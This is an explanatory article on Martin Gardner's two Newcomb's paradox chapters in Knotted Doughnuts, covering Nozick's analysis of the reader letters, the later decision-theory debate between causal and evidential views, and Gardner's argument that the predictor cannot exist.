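# Martin Gardner's Newcomb chapters in Knotted Doughnuts (1986)

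## What are the two Newcomb chapters in Knotted Doughnuts?

Newcomb's paradox is a puzzle about rational choice. A predictor with an excellent record guesses which of two boxes you will take and decides what to put in one of them based on that guess. You then choose, and two widely accepted decision rules lead to opposite choices. William Newcomb, an American physicist, devised the puzzle in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. It reached a wide public in July 1973, when Martin Gardner (1914–2010) wrote about it in "Mathematical Games", his monthly column in Scientific American. So many readers wrote in that Gardner gave their letters to Nozick, whose reply filled most of the March 1974 column.

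Gardner (1986) reprinted the two columns as chapters 13 and 14 (pages 155 to 175) of *Knotted Doughnuts and Other Mathematical Entertainments*. The book was the eleventh collection of his columns, most of them from 1972 to 1974, and its other chapters cover topics such as coincidences, ciphers and the I Ching. He added an addendum to each Newcomb column to bring it up to date. The American Mathematical Society still sells the original 1986 edition as an e-book (AMS, 2020).

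### The puzzle and its two arguments

Two closed boxes, B1 and B2, stand on a table. B1 holds $1,000. B2 holds either $1 million or nothing, and you do not know which. You may take both boxes (two-boxing) or B2 alone (one-boxing), and you cannot change your choice. Earlier, say a week ago, a superior Being, the predictor, forecast what you would do. If he expected you to take B2 alone, he put the million in it. If he expected you to take both boxes or to flip a coin, he left B2 empty. You know all this, he knows that you know it, and so on.

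On page 157 Gardner says you can picture the predictor as God, an intelligence from another planet, or a supercomputer that probes your brain. You need only believe that the predictions are "almost certainly" correct. You don't have to assume determinism, the doctrine that earlier states of the world fix everything that happens later.

| | He expects you to take only B2 | He expects you to take both boxes |
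|---|---|---|
| **You take only B2** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **You take both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The case for one-boxing starts from the predictor's record. If you take both boxes, he has almost certainly foreseen it and left B2 empty, and you will go home with $1,000. If you take B2 alone, he has almost certainly foreseen that too, and you will go home with $1 million. To put numbers on this, multiply each payoff by its probability given your choice and add up the results. The total is the expected utility of the choice, utility being the value of an outcome to you, which for the moment can stand as its value in dollars. Gardner sets the predictor's accuracy at a deliberately modest 90 percent:

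- Both boxes: 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $900 + $100,100 = $101,000
- B2 alone: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

The expected-utility argument therefore favours one-boxing by almost nine to one.

One-boxing has the higher expected value even if the predictor is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. *Robert Nozick et le libre arbitre* (2026), a French account of the two columns, gives the general formulas, with p for the probability that the predictor is right. Two-boxing is worth 1,000p + 1,001,000(1 − p) dollars, which simplifies to 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p. One-boxing is worth 1,000,000p. One-boxing is therefore worth more when 2,000,000p is greater than 1,001,000, that is, when p is greater than 0.5005.

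That threshold is one half plus half the ratio of the small prize to the large one. If B1 held $500,000, the predictor would have to be right more than 75 percent of the time. The calculation assumes that the predictor is equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers. Without that assumption, and with the original prizes, the probability that the million is there must be more than 0.001 higher if you one-box than if you two-box.

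The case for two-boxing rests on the dominance principle, not on the predictor's record. An option dominates the others if it does at least as well as they do in every case and better in at least one, and the principle is that you should choose such an option when you have one. The predictor made his move a week ago and left. The million is either in B2 or not, and nothing you do now can change that, since the puzzle excludes "backward causality", in which a present act affects the past. In either column of the table, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more, so it dominates taking only B2.

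Chapter 13 largely paraphrases a paper by Nozick, who had tried to make each argument as strong as he could. Suppose that in every earlier trial the two-boxers got $1,000 and the one-boxers got $1 million. A friend looking on could sensibly bet, at long odds, that you will get only $1,000 if you take both boxes. You could make the same bet after choosing but before finding out what you got. But now suppose that the far side of B2 is transparent and your friend can see inside. He says nothing, but you know he hopes you will take both boxes, whatever he sees.

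Two tables in chapter 14 show that the two arguments use the same four payoffs but sort them differently. The columns are "million in B2" and "no million in B2" for the dominance argument, and "he predicts correctly" and "he predicts incorrectly" for the expected-utility argument. In the expected-utility table, two-boxing pays $1,000 or $1,001,000, one-boxing pays $1,000,000 or nothing, and neither choice dominates. The probability that the predictor is right is the same for both choices, but the probability that the million is in B2 differs between them. The two camps disagree about whether that difference should count, given that your choice does not cause it.

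### From Newcomb to Gardner

Newcomb worked at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory of the University of California. He thought of the puzzle while considering the prisoner's dilemma, a problem in game theory in which each of two prisoners does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both kept silent than if both informed. Newcomb never published his puzzle. Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, report that he invented it to test his own ideas. Gregory Benford, a physicist who wrote several papers with Newcomb, often discussed it with him. Newcomb said he would just take the one box, because he saw no reason to fight a God-like being.

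Martin David Kruskal, a Princeton mathematician and a friend of both Newcomb and Nozick, told Nozick about the puzzle in 1963. Nozick thought about it on and off for five years before publishing "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice" in a volume in honour of the philosopher of science Carl Hempel. He wrote there, "It is a beautiful problem. I wish it were mine."

By Gardner's account, Nozick concluded that you should take only B2 if you are certain the predictor is right about you, but both boxes if there is any chance of an error, even once in 20 billion cases. Nozick was uneasy with this conclusion because it makes the choice depend on the difference between a minute error rate and none, and he could not explain why certainty would defeat the dominance argument when near-certainty does not. Gardner contrasted his view with that of Maya Bar-Hillel and Avishai Margalit of the Hebrew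 University in Jerusalem, who recommended taking only B2 even with a fallible predictor, and he counted Newcomb and Kruskal on their side.

### Free will and the prime number

Gardner approached the puzzle through free will. Scientific American lists the 1973 column as "Free will revisited, with a mind-bending prediction paradox by William Newcomb", and the opening pages of chapter 13 are about free will. If determinism is true, it is hard to see why anyone should work for a better future, or how you can blame people who could not have acted otherwise. If choices have no cause, they look haphazard, like the output of a randomizer in the head, which is not what anyone means by freedom. Gardner contrasts John Dewey, who on Gardner's reading thought that the past wholly determines what people do, with his fellow pragmatist William James, who held that even God could know the future only in part.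 Immanuel Kant and the physicist Niels Bohr represent a third view, that both descriptions hold but human thought cannot reconcile them. Gardner illustrates this view with a rhyme by Piet Hein in which life is two locked boxes, each containing the other's key.

Some people take B2 alone because they think causes can run backward in time, so that their choice fills or empties the box. Newcomb devised a variant for them, which Gardner gives on pages 160 and 161. Both boxes are transparent. B1 holds $1,000, and B2 holds a slip of paper with a fairly large whole number on it. You get $1 million if the number is prime, but you may not test it until you have chosen. The predictor has written a prime if he expects you to take B2 alone and a composite number if he expects you to take both. Your choice can't turn a composite number into a prime, so there seems to be no reason to leave the $1,000 behind.

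Nozick answers this in chapter 14. A believer in backward causality can hold that your choice affects which number the predictor wrote down, without holding that it alters the properties of a number. The reply is sound, and the variant is weaker than it first seems. Gardner thought that neither this variant nor his own, in which 100 small boxes hold $10 each and one of them may also hold a diamond, added anything essentially new.

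At the end of the chapter, Gardner wonders whether either camp has done more than repeat its case "loudly and slowly", a phrase of Nozick's. He then asks whether the paradox "validates free will by invalidating the possibility, in principle, of a predictor" who can guess a choice between two equally rational actions with better than 50 percent accuracy. *The Top Ten Martin Gardner Scientific American Articles*, a list drawn up for the centenary of his birth, quotes the question in the same words from the 1973 column, so he had raised the idea as a question thirteen years before he published the book in which he argued for it.

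### The letters

The mail came to more than 650 pages. Wolpert and Benford have Gardner saying, after the second column, that the subject had brought in more letters than any other. The centenary list has a more cautious version, in which Gardner in 1993 named Newcomb's paradox as one of five subjects that he remembered as drawing the most response. Nozick sorted the first 148 letters from readers who had tried to resolve the puzzle:

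| Position | Letters | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Take only B2 | 89 | 60% |
| Take both boxes | 37 | 25% |
| The conditions are impossible or inconsistent | 13 | 9% |
| Cheat in some way | 5 | 3% |
| The predictor cannot exist, since assuming him leads to a contradiction | 4 | 3% |

One-boxers outnumbered two-boxers by 2.4 to one (Nozick rounds this to "about 2.5"). Nozick's own friends and students had split almost evenly. People who write to a magazine about a puzzle are a self-selected group, so the count is poor evidence of public opinion, though it does show that the magazine's readers leaned toward one-boxing.

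Many one-boxers calculated that taking one box has the higher expected utility if the predictor is right with probability above 0.5005, and thought this settled the problem. Nozick pointed out that they were assuming each extra dollar is worth as much as the last, and that the cutoff shifts for anyone who values money differently. Others argued that the predictor would foresee any attempt to outwit him by dominance reasoning, which would leave you with $1,000. Nozick replied that this was too simple, because the two-boxer expects to get only $1,000 and still thinks it best to take both boxes. Several two-boxers lamented that rational people would do worse here than irrational ones, but they still favored taking both boxes.

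Few two-boxers tried to explain where the one-boxers had gone wrong. One who did was William Bamberger, an economist at Wayne State University. He argued that one-boxers compare the average winnings of people who take one box with those of people who take two, when the question is what each choice would pay a given person. Some readers wanted to know when the prediction took place. If it came after they had begun to think about the problem, they would try hard to become one-boxers, and a few hoped to switch to two boxes at the last minute. Nozick remarked that they gave the predictor too little credit.

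Mohan Kalelkar, a physicist at Columbia University, attacked the premise that the million is already either in box B2 or not. He wrote that an electron in the two-slit experiment does not go through one definite slit, and that perhaps B2 likewise has no definite contents until you open it. Nozick asked what happens to this argument if someone has been looking into B2 through its transparent far side for a week, which seems to leave the decision unchanged.

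His longest answer was to a more technical objection. Many readers wrote that the dominance principle applies only when the state of the world is probabilistically independent of your choice, meaning that its probability is the same whatever you choose. They argued that the contents of B2 are not independent in this sense, so you should use expected utility instead. Nozick had formulated this rule in 1969 and rejected it because of the following case.

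A man knows that either S or T is his father. S died in his thirties of a painful inherited disease, and if S is the father, the son will die of it too. T did not carry the gene. The gene also inclines people toward scholarly behaviour. The man must choose between graduate school and professional baseball, and he would be somewhat happier as an academic whether or not he is going to fall ill. He reasons that becoming an academic would show that he probably has the tendency, and therefore has the gene and will die young, so he chooses baseball. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild", and he seems right, because the choice is evidence about who the man's father is but does not change who his father is.

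The academic life here corresponds to taking both boxes, since it is the better option in either state, and having S for a father corresponds to an empty B2. Nozick concluded that a mere correlation between acts and states is no reason to give up dominance, and that one has to ask whether the act influences the state. He did not claim that the example settles Newcomb's puzzle. He wrote that anyone who offers a parallel case must also explain why that case is obvious and Newcomb's is not. He asked the same of one-boxers such as Robert Heppe of Fairfax, Virginia, who called the puzzle equivalent to a game in which you move first and openly. Nozick had already conceded a weakness in his example in 1969. The man's preference for the academic life seems to be as good a sign of the tendency as his choice would be, so choosing baseball against his inclination should not reassure him.

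Richard Miles of Los Altos, California, proposed to cheat by selling a bystander the contents of whatever he took for $10,000 before he chose. Isaac Asimov, the science-fiction writer, treated the puzzle as a matter of honour. He wrote that he was a determinist, but that any human being worthy of the name would prefer free will, and that he would take both boxes without hesitation. If B2 proved empty, he would have given up a million for "a snap of the finger in the face of the Almighty". If it proved full, he would have shown that God is not omniscient. He thought that taking B2 alone meant accepting slavery for money. Nozick observed that no one had written in with the opposite argument, which works just as well, that if you take B2 alone, you either get $1 million or prove the predictor fallible. Asimov also valued defiance for its own sake, which changes the payoffs and so doesn't resolve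 the original problem.

Some readers thought the conditions impossible. George Fredericks, a physicist at the University of Texas, argued that the predictor would have to know about every light signal due to reach your eyes, and would need information that travels faster than light. Others said that near-certain prediction rules out free will, and with it any real choice. Nozick doubted this, since choices appear to be what the predictor predicts. He added that determinism and predictability do not entail each other. If backward causality is possible, an uncaused decision might cause an earlier prediction. The laws of nature might also determine every event without being recursive, in which case no computation could work out what they determine.

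Nozick concluded that the letters did not "lay the problem to rest". He wrote that publishing his paper had rid him of the puzzle, but that the readers had started him thinking about it again.

### What the reprint changed

Gardner signed the March 1974 column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, and opened it with a short introduction. He introduced Nozick and Newcomb and asked readers who wished to write again to read Nozick's original paper first. The rest of the discussion was the text Nozick had sent him in October. For the book, Gardner cut the introduction, put Nozick's name under the title, changed "problem" in the title to "paradox", and left out the notes on other puzzles that had ended the column. In the column, Nozick wrote that you know "this magazine" is before you only if its being there helps to explain your belief. The book refers to a page instead of a magazine, but Nozick's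 argument is the same in both versions.

The 1973 column became the chapter "Newcomb's Paradox". It now refers the reader to the next chapter's bibliography, though it dates Nozick's paper to 1970 and the bibliography gives 1969. The addendum, on page 161, is mostly about Nozick. Gardner recalls taking the letters in a large carton on a visit to the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at M.I.T., having lunch with Nozick at Harvard, and leaving the carton on Nozick's desk. He then describes Nozick's later books and prizes, and remarks that as far as he knows Nozick has not written about the paradox since. The remark was correct in 1986, but Nozick took up the paradox again in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), as Schmidtz and Wright (2008) note in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*.

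The addendum to chapter 14 is longer. Gardner states his own view that the predictor cannot exist on pages 171 and 172. A bibliography of 27 works follows, running from Nozick's paper to a 1985 collection of essays on Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma.

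## What does the bibliography show of the debate after 1974?

Gardner's bibliography for *Newcomb's Paradox* and its sequel lists 27 works from 1969 to 1985. Only three came out before 1974: Nozick's original paper, a 1971 book on game theory by Nigel Howard, and a 1972 paper by Bar-Hillel and Margalit. Gardner commented on eleven entries. Eight of these comments are on the first eleven entries, which run to January 1978. The other three are among the sixteen later entries, on works by a physicist, a political scientist and a philosopher who suspected fraud. The main philosophical advance came in those later years, but the book gives readers only the titles of that work.

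### The papers that Gardner annotated

Bar-Hillel and Margalit argued for one-boxing without claiming that your choice causes the million to be there. They said that you could outwit the predictor only by knowing what he had predicted, and that you cannot know or even usefully guess this before you choose. They concluded that, since people who take B2 alone nearly always find the million, you can do no better than to act as if the link were causal. They state the one-boxer's position clearly, but Nozick's reply to the letter-writers, that the two-boxer is not trying to outwit anyone, applies to their argument too.

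George Schlesinger took the other side in 1974. According to Gardner's summary, he held that you should take both boxes and that no amount of evidence could show the predictor to be better than chance. The philosopher of religion William Lane Craig sets out Schlesinger's reasoning in *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox* (1987). It starts from Nozick's friend, who can see into B2 and hopes you will take both boxes. A well-informed well-wisher always advises what is in your best interests. If one-boxing were correct, following his advice would not be in your best interests, so it would not be in your best interests to do what is in your best interests.

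In *The Unpredictability of Some Human Choices*, Schlesinger (1977) argued that some part of the story must be false because it leads to a contradiction. Someone can certainly put two boxes in front of a player, but nobody has observed that the predictor is almost infallible. People inferred this from his record, and Schlesinger rejected the inference.

The contradiction seems to depend on an ambiguity in "best interests". The best choice given the friend's knowledge can differ from the best choice given yours. A friend who knew that your house would not burn down this year would tell you not to insure it, but it would still be sensible for you to buy the insurance. Newcomb's case is harder because you know in advance what the friend would advise. That helps the two-boxer, but a one-boxer who disregards the advice is not contradicting himself, and the argument gives no reason to doubt the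 predictor's record.

T. M. Benditt and David J. Ross attacked Schlesinger's reasoning in 1976 and concluded that the only rational choice was to take B2 alone. Schlesinger defended himself in the same journal that year. Craig later gave another reply, arguing that a friend who trusts the predictor will simply be glad you are about to take one box if he sees the million, and sorry you are about to take two if he sees nothing.

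James Cargile and Don Locke both thought the puzzle left too much out. Cargile wrote in 1975 that you could not identify the right choice without more information. Locke wrote in 1978 that the situation was too loosely defined for decision theory to apply, but that he would still take both boxes and expected to get only $1,000. He cited Nozick's count of the letters as evidence that the less rational outnumbered the rational by five to two.

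Three of the annotated entries are by Steven J. Brams, who connected the puzzle with the prisoner's dilemma and analysed it with the theory of metagames, the subject of Howard's book. A metagame is a larger game built out of the original one, in which a player chooses a rule for responding to the other player instead of a single move. C. M. Langan (1990), the editor of a high-IQ society's journal called Noesis, worked out the first metagame for Newcomb's puzzle. The predictor has four possible rules:

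| | Always expect one box | Expect what you will in fact do | Expect the opposite | Always expect two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **You take only B2** | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| **You take both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If the predictor cares only about being right, the second rule suits him best, since it makes him right whatever you do. Once you see this, you take B2 alone. Neither of you could then do better by changing only your own choice, so the two choices form an equilibrium. Two-boxing also no longer dominates, because it pays less than taking B2 alone in the second column.

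This column assumes a predictor whose move follows your actual choice. But in the original puzzle he has already moved, and the two camps disagree about whether you may reason as though he had not. Langan, who was promoting his own solution, objected that nothing stops a player from exploiting the other's good faith, and that metagames do not explain how the predictor got his record.

Gardner reports that Brams recommended taking one box if you think the predictor's accuracy is above the 0.5005 threshold, and being indifferent if you think it is below. The second recommendation looks wrong, because below the threshold two-boxing has the higher expected utility and is also dominant.

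The philosopher Max Black wrote in 1983 that the predictor was so unlikely to exist that anyone facing the choice should "suspect fraud" and take both boxes to be safe. Gardner shared the suspicion. It is reasonable given the evidence, but whether taking both boxes is safe depends on the kind of fraud. If a conjurer secretly empties B2 whenever a player reaches for both boxes, reaching for both causes the loss of the million, so the player should take B2 alone.

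Gardner called the physicist Fred Alan Wolf's *Taking the Quantum Leap* (1981) "the funniest attempt at resolution yet". Wolf thought B2 had no contents until you observed them, so choosing both boxes made B2 empty and choosing B2 alone put the million in it. Kalelkar's letter had suggested something similar, and Nozick's question about an onlooker applies equally to Wolf's idea.

### Two kinds of expected utility

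The entry for Allan Gibbard and William Harper gives only the details of a reprint, without comment. Their *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978) became the classic statement of causal decision theory, on which you should rate an act only by what it would bring about. They had circulated a discussion-paper version as early as January 1976.

They start from the difference between evidence and cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates it with a coin whose bias you do not know. Heads on one toss is some evidence that the next will be heads too, though the first toss does not affect the second. Similarly, taking only B2 is evidence that the million is there but does not cause it to be there.

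Dorst (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, sets out the two formulas. Let A be an act, let S stand for each of its possible outcomes, and let D(S) be how desirable that outcome is. Then:

- V(A) = the sum, over all outcomes, of P(S given A) × D(S)
- U(A) = the sum, over all outcomes, of P(if I did A, then S would happen) × D(S)

V belongs to evidential decision theory, the view that you should rate an act by what you would expect to get if you learned that you had done it. Richard Jeffrey had developed the standard version. U replaces V's conditional probability with the probability of a counterfactual, a statement about what would happen if you did something.

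For a predictor who is right 90 percent of the time, V is the calculation that Gardner made in chapter 13. One-boxing comes to $900,000 and two-boxing to $101,000. To work out U, let q be your probability that the million is already in B2. Your choice cannot change the contents, so the million would be there with probability q if you took one box, and with the same probability if you took both:

- U(B2 alone) = 1,000,000q
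- U(both boxes) = 1,001,000q + 1,000(1 − q) = 1,000,000q + 1,000

Two-boxing is therefore better by $1,000, whatever the value of q. This is the dominance argument written as an expected-utility calculation. It also makes precise Nozick's suggestion that you should ask whether an act influences a state, not just whether the two are correlated.

Gibbard and Harper had their own version of his graduate-school case, which Craig summarises. King Solomon wants to commit adultery but learns that kings who do so tend to lack charisma, and that kings without charisma tend to face revolts. In the example, charisma is entirely genetic, so holding back would be welcome evidence about his genes but would not improve them. It would therefore be foolish to hold back for that reason. Gibbard and Harper concluded that the utility of an act should not measure "the degree to which news of the act ought to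 cheer the agent".

The causal theory also removes Nozick's distinction between a predictor who is certain to be right and one who is almost certain. Gibbard and Harper recommended two boxes in both cases. Evidential decision theory also treats the two cases alike, since it recommends one box for any predictor above the accuracy threshold.

One-boxers still end up with more money. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), David Lewis replied for the two-boxers that they had never had a choice about the million, because the predictor had reserved the riches for irrational people and B2 was already empty when they chose. But Lewis concluded, with regret, that one-boxers did not have to agree that a good enough predictor could always make irrationality profitable.

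Lewis imagines a predictor who promises the million to anyone he expects to make the choice that is irrational by the evidential standard. For anyone who believes the promise, making that choice is excellent evidence of getting the million, so the choice is rational by the same standard. This is a contradiction, so no such predictor is possible. One-boxers can therefore still treat two-boxers' smaller winnings as a sign of error, which two-boxers can still deny. Lewis, a committed two-boxer, conceded that this was a standoff.

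### What would have happened otherwise?

The calculation of U depends on how you read "if I took both boxes". Lewis held the past fixed, so if the million is in B2 and you are about to take B2 alone, taking both would bring you $1,001,000. In a 1981 paper that Gardner listed without comment, Terence Horgan argued that you should instead hold the predictor's accuracy fixed. His reason was that you are almost sure the predictor has foreseen your actual choice, so if you imagine taking both boxes, you should imagine that the predictor foresaw that too. On this reading, taking both would bring you only $1,000. Philosophers call such a statement a backtracking counterfactual, because you imagine a different past to fit a different present.

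Dorst pressed a similar point against Gibbard and Harper. If the predictor would be right in every situation close to the actual one, then B2 would hold the million if you took it alone and would be empty if you took both, so U itself comes to $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing. Dorst concluded that counterfactuals are too crude a way to pick out causes, not that choices change the past. In his example, a man's only chance ever to visit the zoo is today. If he goes, it was true a year ago that he was one year away from going to the zoo, and if he stays at home, it was not. The past fact varies with his choice, though he does not cause it. A causal decision theorist can accept Dorst's conclusion and look for a better way to pick out causes.

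Ellery Eells, who has four unannotated entries in Gardner's bibliography, accused Horgan of assuming the backtracking reading he was trying to justify. Horgan denied this, as Craig recounts, but came to see the debate as a "hopeless stalemate", a phrase he used in the 1985 collection edited by Richmond Campbell and Lanning Sowden, the last entry in the bibliography.

Isaac Levi, who has three bare entries in the bibliography, raised a different difficulty. Even if most of the predictor's one-box predictions and most of his two-box predictions came true, it does not follow that most one-boxers found the million. Suppose he expects ten of 100,000 players to take one box, and nine do. He expects the other 99,990 to take both, and 89,991 do. He is right 90 percent of the time with each kind of prediction. But 10,008 people have taken one box and only nine of them have found the million, so the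 one-boxers average about $899. The two-boxers average about $1,011.

Levi was right about the logic, and concluded that the puzzle as usually stated does not favour either choice. But his example needs very lopsided numbers. Horgan replied by stipulating that nearly all earlier one-boxers had received $1 million and nearly all two-boxers $1,000. Craig points out that Nozick's original paper already included much the same stipulation.

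### The prisoner's dilemma as a Newcomb problem

Newcomb had arrived at his puzzle through the prisoner's dilemma, and Brams had argued that the two were closely related. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, went further and argued that they were the same problem. He described the prisoners' choices in terms of boxes. Each prisoner may take $1,000 or leave it, and each gets $1 million if, and only if, the other leaves his $1,000. Taking the $1,000 corresponds to informing on the other prisoner. Each prisoner is $1,000 better off taking it whatever the other does, but if both take it, they get $1,000 each instead of $1 million.

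Newcomb's puzzle differs only in that your million depends on a prediction that you will leave the $1,000. Lewis removed this difference in steps. The prediction need not come first, as long as your choice has no effect on it. No one even has to make a prediction, as long as the million depends on some process that could be used to make one. A good process would be to put a replica of you in the same situation and see what it does. The most readily available replica is another person facing the same choice, such as your fellow prisoner.

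Lewis showed that the partner need not be a very good replica of the prisoner. With these prizes, the two theories give different answers once the prisoner estimates his partner's reliability, averaged over the prisoner's two possible choices, at more than 0.5005. A prisoner who thinks his partner is even slightly more likely than not to choose as he does is therefore in a Newcomb problem. If he sees no such connection, under both theories he should take the money.

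Some philosophers had refused to trust their intuitions about Newcomb's problem because it was so far from real life. Lewis answered that prisoner's dilemmas, which he treated as a version of the problem, are "deplorably common". His version also avoids Black's objection, since nobody would suspect fraud on hearing that two people in the same position often decide alike.

### What the list leaves out

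Gardner opens his addendum by remarking how far philosophers are from agreement, but he never discusses causal decision theory there. The theory's basic idea does appear in chapter 14, where Nozick asks whether the act influences the state. The chapters give no sign that philosophers had since built a general theory of choice on that question.

The list includes Lewis's 1979 paper but omits both of his 1981 papers, "Why Ain'cha Rich?" and "Causal Decision Theory". It also omits J. L. Mackie's 1977 paper on the direction of causation, which is more surprising because its conclusion is so close to Gardner's. The blogger thiagovscoelho (2025) quotes Mackie in *Against Newcomb* as saying that the paradoxical situation is "of a kind that simply cannot occur". Readers could have filled these gaps from the much fuller bibliography in the Campbell and Sowden collection.

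Gardner apparently did not extend the list for some years. In January 1990 Langan reported that Gardner had sent him an annotated bibliography of 27 entries, running from 1969 to 1985, along with his latest remarks on the paradox.

Nozick returned to the puzzle in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), which was published too late for either list. He observed that people change their minds when the amount in B1 changes, which suggests that few are wholly confident in either principle. He proposed giving some weight to each principle and a further weight to what an act symbolises.

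If we ignore symbolism, one-boxing with the original prizes and a 90 percent accurate predictor is $799,000 better on the evidential calculation and $1,000 worse on the causal one. Under the proposal, one-boxing is then the better choice if the evidential calculation gets more than 1/800 of the weight. With $900,000 in B1 and a 99 percent accurate predictor, that threshold rises to about 92 percent. The proposal explains why the size of the prizes seems to matter, but it does not settle how much weight each calculation deserves.

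### Readers and philosophers

Of the letters Nozick counted, 60 percent favoured one box and 25 percent favoured both. Professional philosophers lean the other way. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, according to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 39 percent of those who answered the question accepted or leaned toward two boxes, 31 percent accepted or leaned toward one, and about 31 percent gave another answer. Another 714 of the 1,785 respondents skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough. Among the 48 decision theorists who answered, 73 percent favoured two boxes and 21 percent favoured one. The specialists have moved a long way toward the causal theory, but philosophers as a whole have not reached a consensus.

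Part of the difference may come from how people understand the story. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reviews two earlier experiments, in which 17 of 19 people and 26 of 40 took one box, and reports two new studies. Most participants in the first new study took one box, but most in the second took both. The researchers attribute the change to the second study's description, which did more to rule out backward causality. Some of Gardner's correspondents may likewise have taken one box because they imagined that their choice could affect the earlier prediction.

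The researchers also tested whether participants distinguished the choice they would make from the choice they would hope to learn they had made, a distinction that causal decision theorists consider crucial. A causal decision theorist who had forgotten his choice would hope to learn that he had taken B2 alone, since he would then almost certainly be rich, but he would still take both boxes if he had the choice to make. The two-boxers in the study did not make this distinction, so they seem to have reached the causal theorists' answer for some other reason.

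## What did Gardner himself conclude?

Gardner would have taken both boxes because he thought the predictor could not exist, not because of the dominance argument. He thought anyone who seemed to meet such a predictor should suspect a trick or a mistake. His view matched that of the smallest group of letters he had received on the problem. Only four of the 148 that Nozick counted argued that the predictor leads to a contradiction.

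In the addendum to chapter 14, Gardner called his personal views "tentative" and wrote that his "sympathies" lay with those who deny that the predictor can exist. A page later he asserted outright that it cannot. *Robert Nozick et le libre arbitre* leaves out the hedge and presents the addendum as Gardner's settled opinion, and most of the addendum does read that way.

### The argument in steps

Gardner moves back and forth between examples and conclusions. Put in order, his reasoning is this:

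1. Even if determinism is true, some events are unpredictable in principle, because the prediction can be one of the causes that act on the event.
2. When a prediction acts on the event it is about, contradictions can arise, much as they do when a sentence is about its own truth.
3. If assuming that something exists leads to a contradiction, it does not exist.
4. If Newcomb's predictor existed, one flawless argument would show that the best way to maximise your reward is to take only B2, and another would show that the best way is to take both boxes.
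5. These conclusions contradict each other, so the predictor cannot exist, even if we suppose him to be right only 51 percent of the time.

The comparison in step 2 is with the liar sentence, "This sentence is false." If the sentence is true, then it is false, and if it is false, then it is true. Gardner accepts a standard remedy from logic, which allows talk about a sentence's truth only in a metalanguage, a second language used to discuss the first. Under that rule, the liar sentence does not count as a sentence, so it is neither true nor false. He mentions a similar difficulty with sets that can be members of themselves.

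Bertrand Russell's barber is a closer model for the predictor. The barber shaves everyone who does not shave himself, and nobody else. If he shaves himself, he must not, and if he doesn't, he must, so no one can fit the description. Gardner thought the same was true of the description of the predictor. He had already put Newcomb's paradox in the same chapter as the liar, the barber and a section on metalanguages in *aha! Gotcha* (1982).

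### The shoes and the green light

Gardner's simplest example is a superbeing who knows that you will take off your shoes when you go to bed next Thursday. There is no problem if he keeps this to himself, but if he tells you, he can't count on being right, because you can go to bed with your shoes on. Determinism could still be true, since your contrariness might have causes as old as the universe, and an observer who kept silent might have foreseen it.

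The next example involves no human will. A supercomputer has to predict whether a certain event will happen within three minutes. It turns on a green light for "no" and a red light for "yes". Someone asks it to predict whether the green light will go on.

If the computer answers no, it turns on the green light, so the event happens and the answer is wrong. If it answers yes, it turns on the red light, the green light stays off, and the answer is wrong again. More speed or memory would not help, because the rule for answering makes every prediction false. A second computer could predict the first one's light, as long as its answer had no effect on the first. Like the metalanguage, it would be outside the system it describes.

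Gardner had used a version with a person in place of the machine in the chapter on free will in *The Whys of a Philosophical Scrivener* (1983), his book of philosophical essays. He puts two cards on a table, one marked "yes" and the other "no", and asks you to predict whether a certain event will happen in the room by raising one of them. He bets a million dollars against your loose change that your prediction will be wrong. The event is your raising the "no" card, so you lose whichever card you raise.

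### From two arguments to no predictor

The player in Newcomb's puzzle doesn't hear the prediction, so he can't defy it as you can with the shoes. Gardner instead gets his contradiction from the two arguments about the boxes. "You should take one box" and "you should take both" could both be correct if "should" means something different in each, so he restates them as rival answers to the question of how to maximise your reward. The rest is a proof by contradiction, in which he assumes that the predictor exists, derives two incompatible answers and gives up the assumption.

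This explains why he thought that 51 percent accuracy was already too much. At that level, one-boxing has an expected value of $510,000 and two-boxing $491,000, so the expected-utility argument favours taking only B2. The dominance argument favours taking both boxes at any accuracy. With the original prizes, then, the two arguments conflict as soon as accuracy passes 50.05 percent. If that conflict makes the predictor impossible, a predictor who is right 51 percent of the time is as impossible as one who is almost always right.

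The proof that the predictor cannot exist works only if both arguments are flawless, because a fault in either would remove the contradiction. In chapter 13 Gardner had written that the two arguments could not both be right, and that the problem was to explain why one of them was wrong. Nozick had set the same task in chapter 14. In the addendum Gardner instead accepts both arguments and rejects the situation they describe.

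### The boxes and the eggs

Gardner would suspect that the boxes were either a hoax, as Max Black did, or part of a badly controlled experiment that had produced false data about the predictor's accuracy. On that assumption, he would take both boxes. If the predictor's record is worthless, taking only B2 is no longer evidence that it contains the million, so there is no reason to leave the $1,000.

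He then asks himself what he would do if he granted, against his own view, that the predictor was genuine. If he could persuade himself of it, he says, he "might" take only B2, "even though it would be logically irrational", but he adds that he could not persuade himself. He does not explain why one-boxing would be irrational, though he has just described the argument for it as flawless. Perhaps the dominance argument influenced him more than his even-handed summary of the two arguments suggests.

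To show what he means, Gardner imagines that someone asks him to put 91 eggs in 13 boxes, seven to a box, and adds that an experiment has proved 91 to be prime. He will receive $1 million for each egg left over, or ten cents if there are none. If 91 were prime, at least one egg would be left over. But 91 is 7 × 13, so Gardner would put seven eggs in each box, take his ten cents and "not worry about having made a bad decision".

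In this story, the experiment corresponds to the predictor's record, and the ten cents to the $1,000 in B1. The story is meant to show that you need not regret missing a prize that depended on something impossible. No experiment could make 91 prime, and if the predictor is impossible in the same sense, no run of successes could show that he exists. The story illustrates how Gardner would behave if he had already established that the predictor is impossible, but it gives no further reason to think so.

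### What he thought about free will

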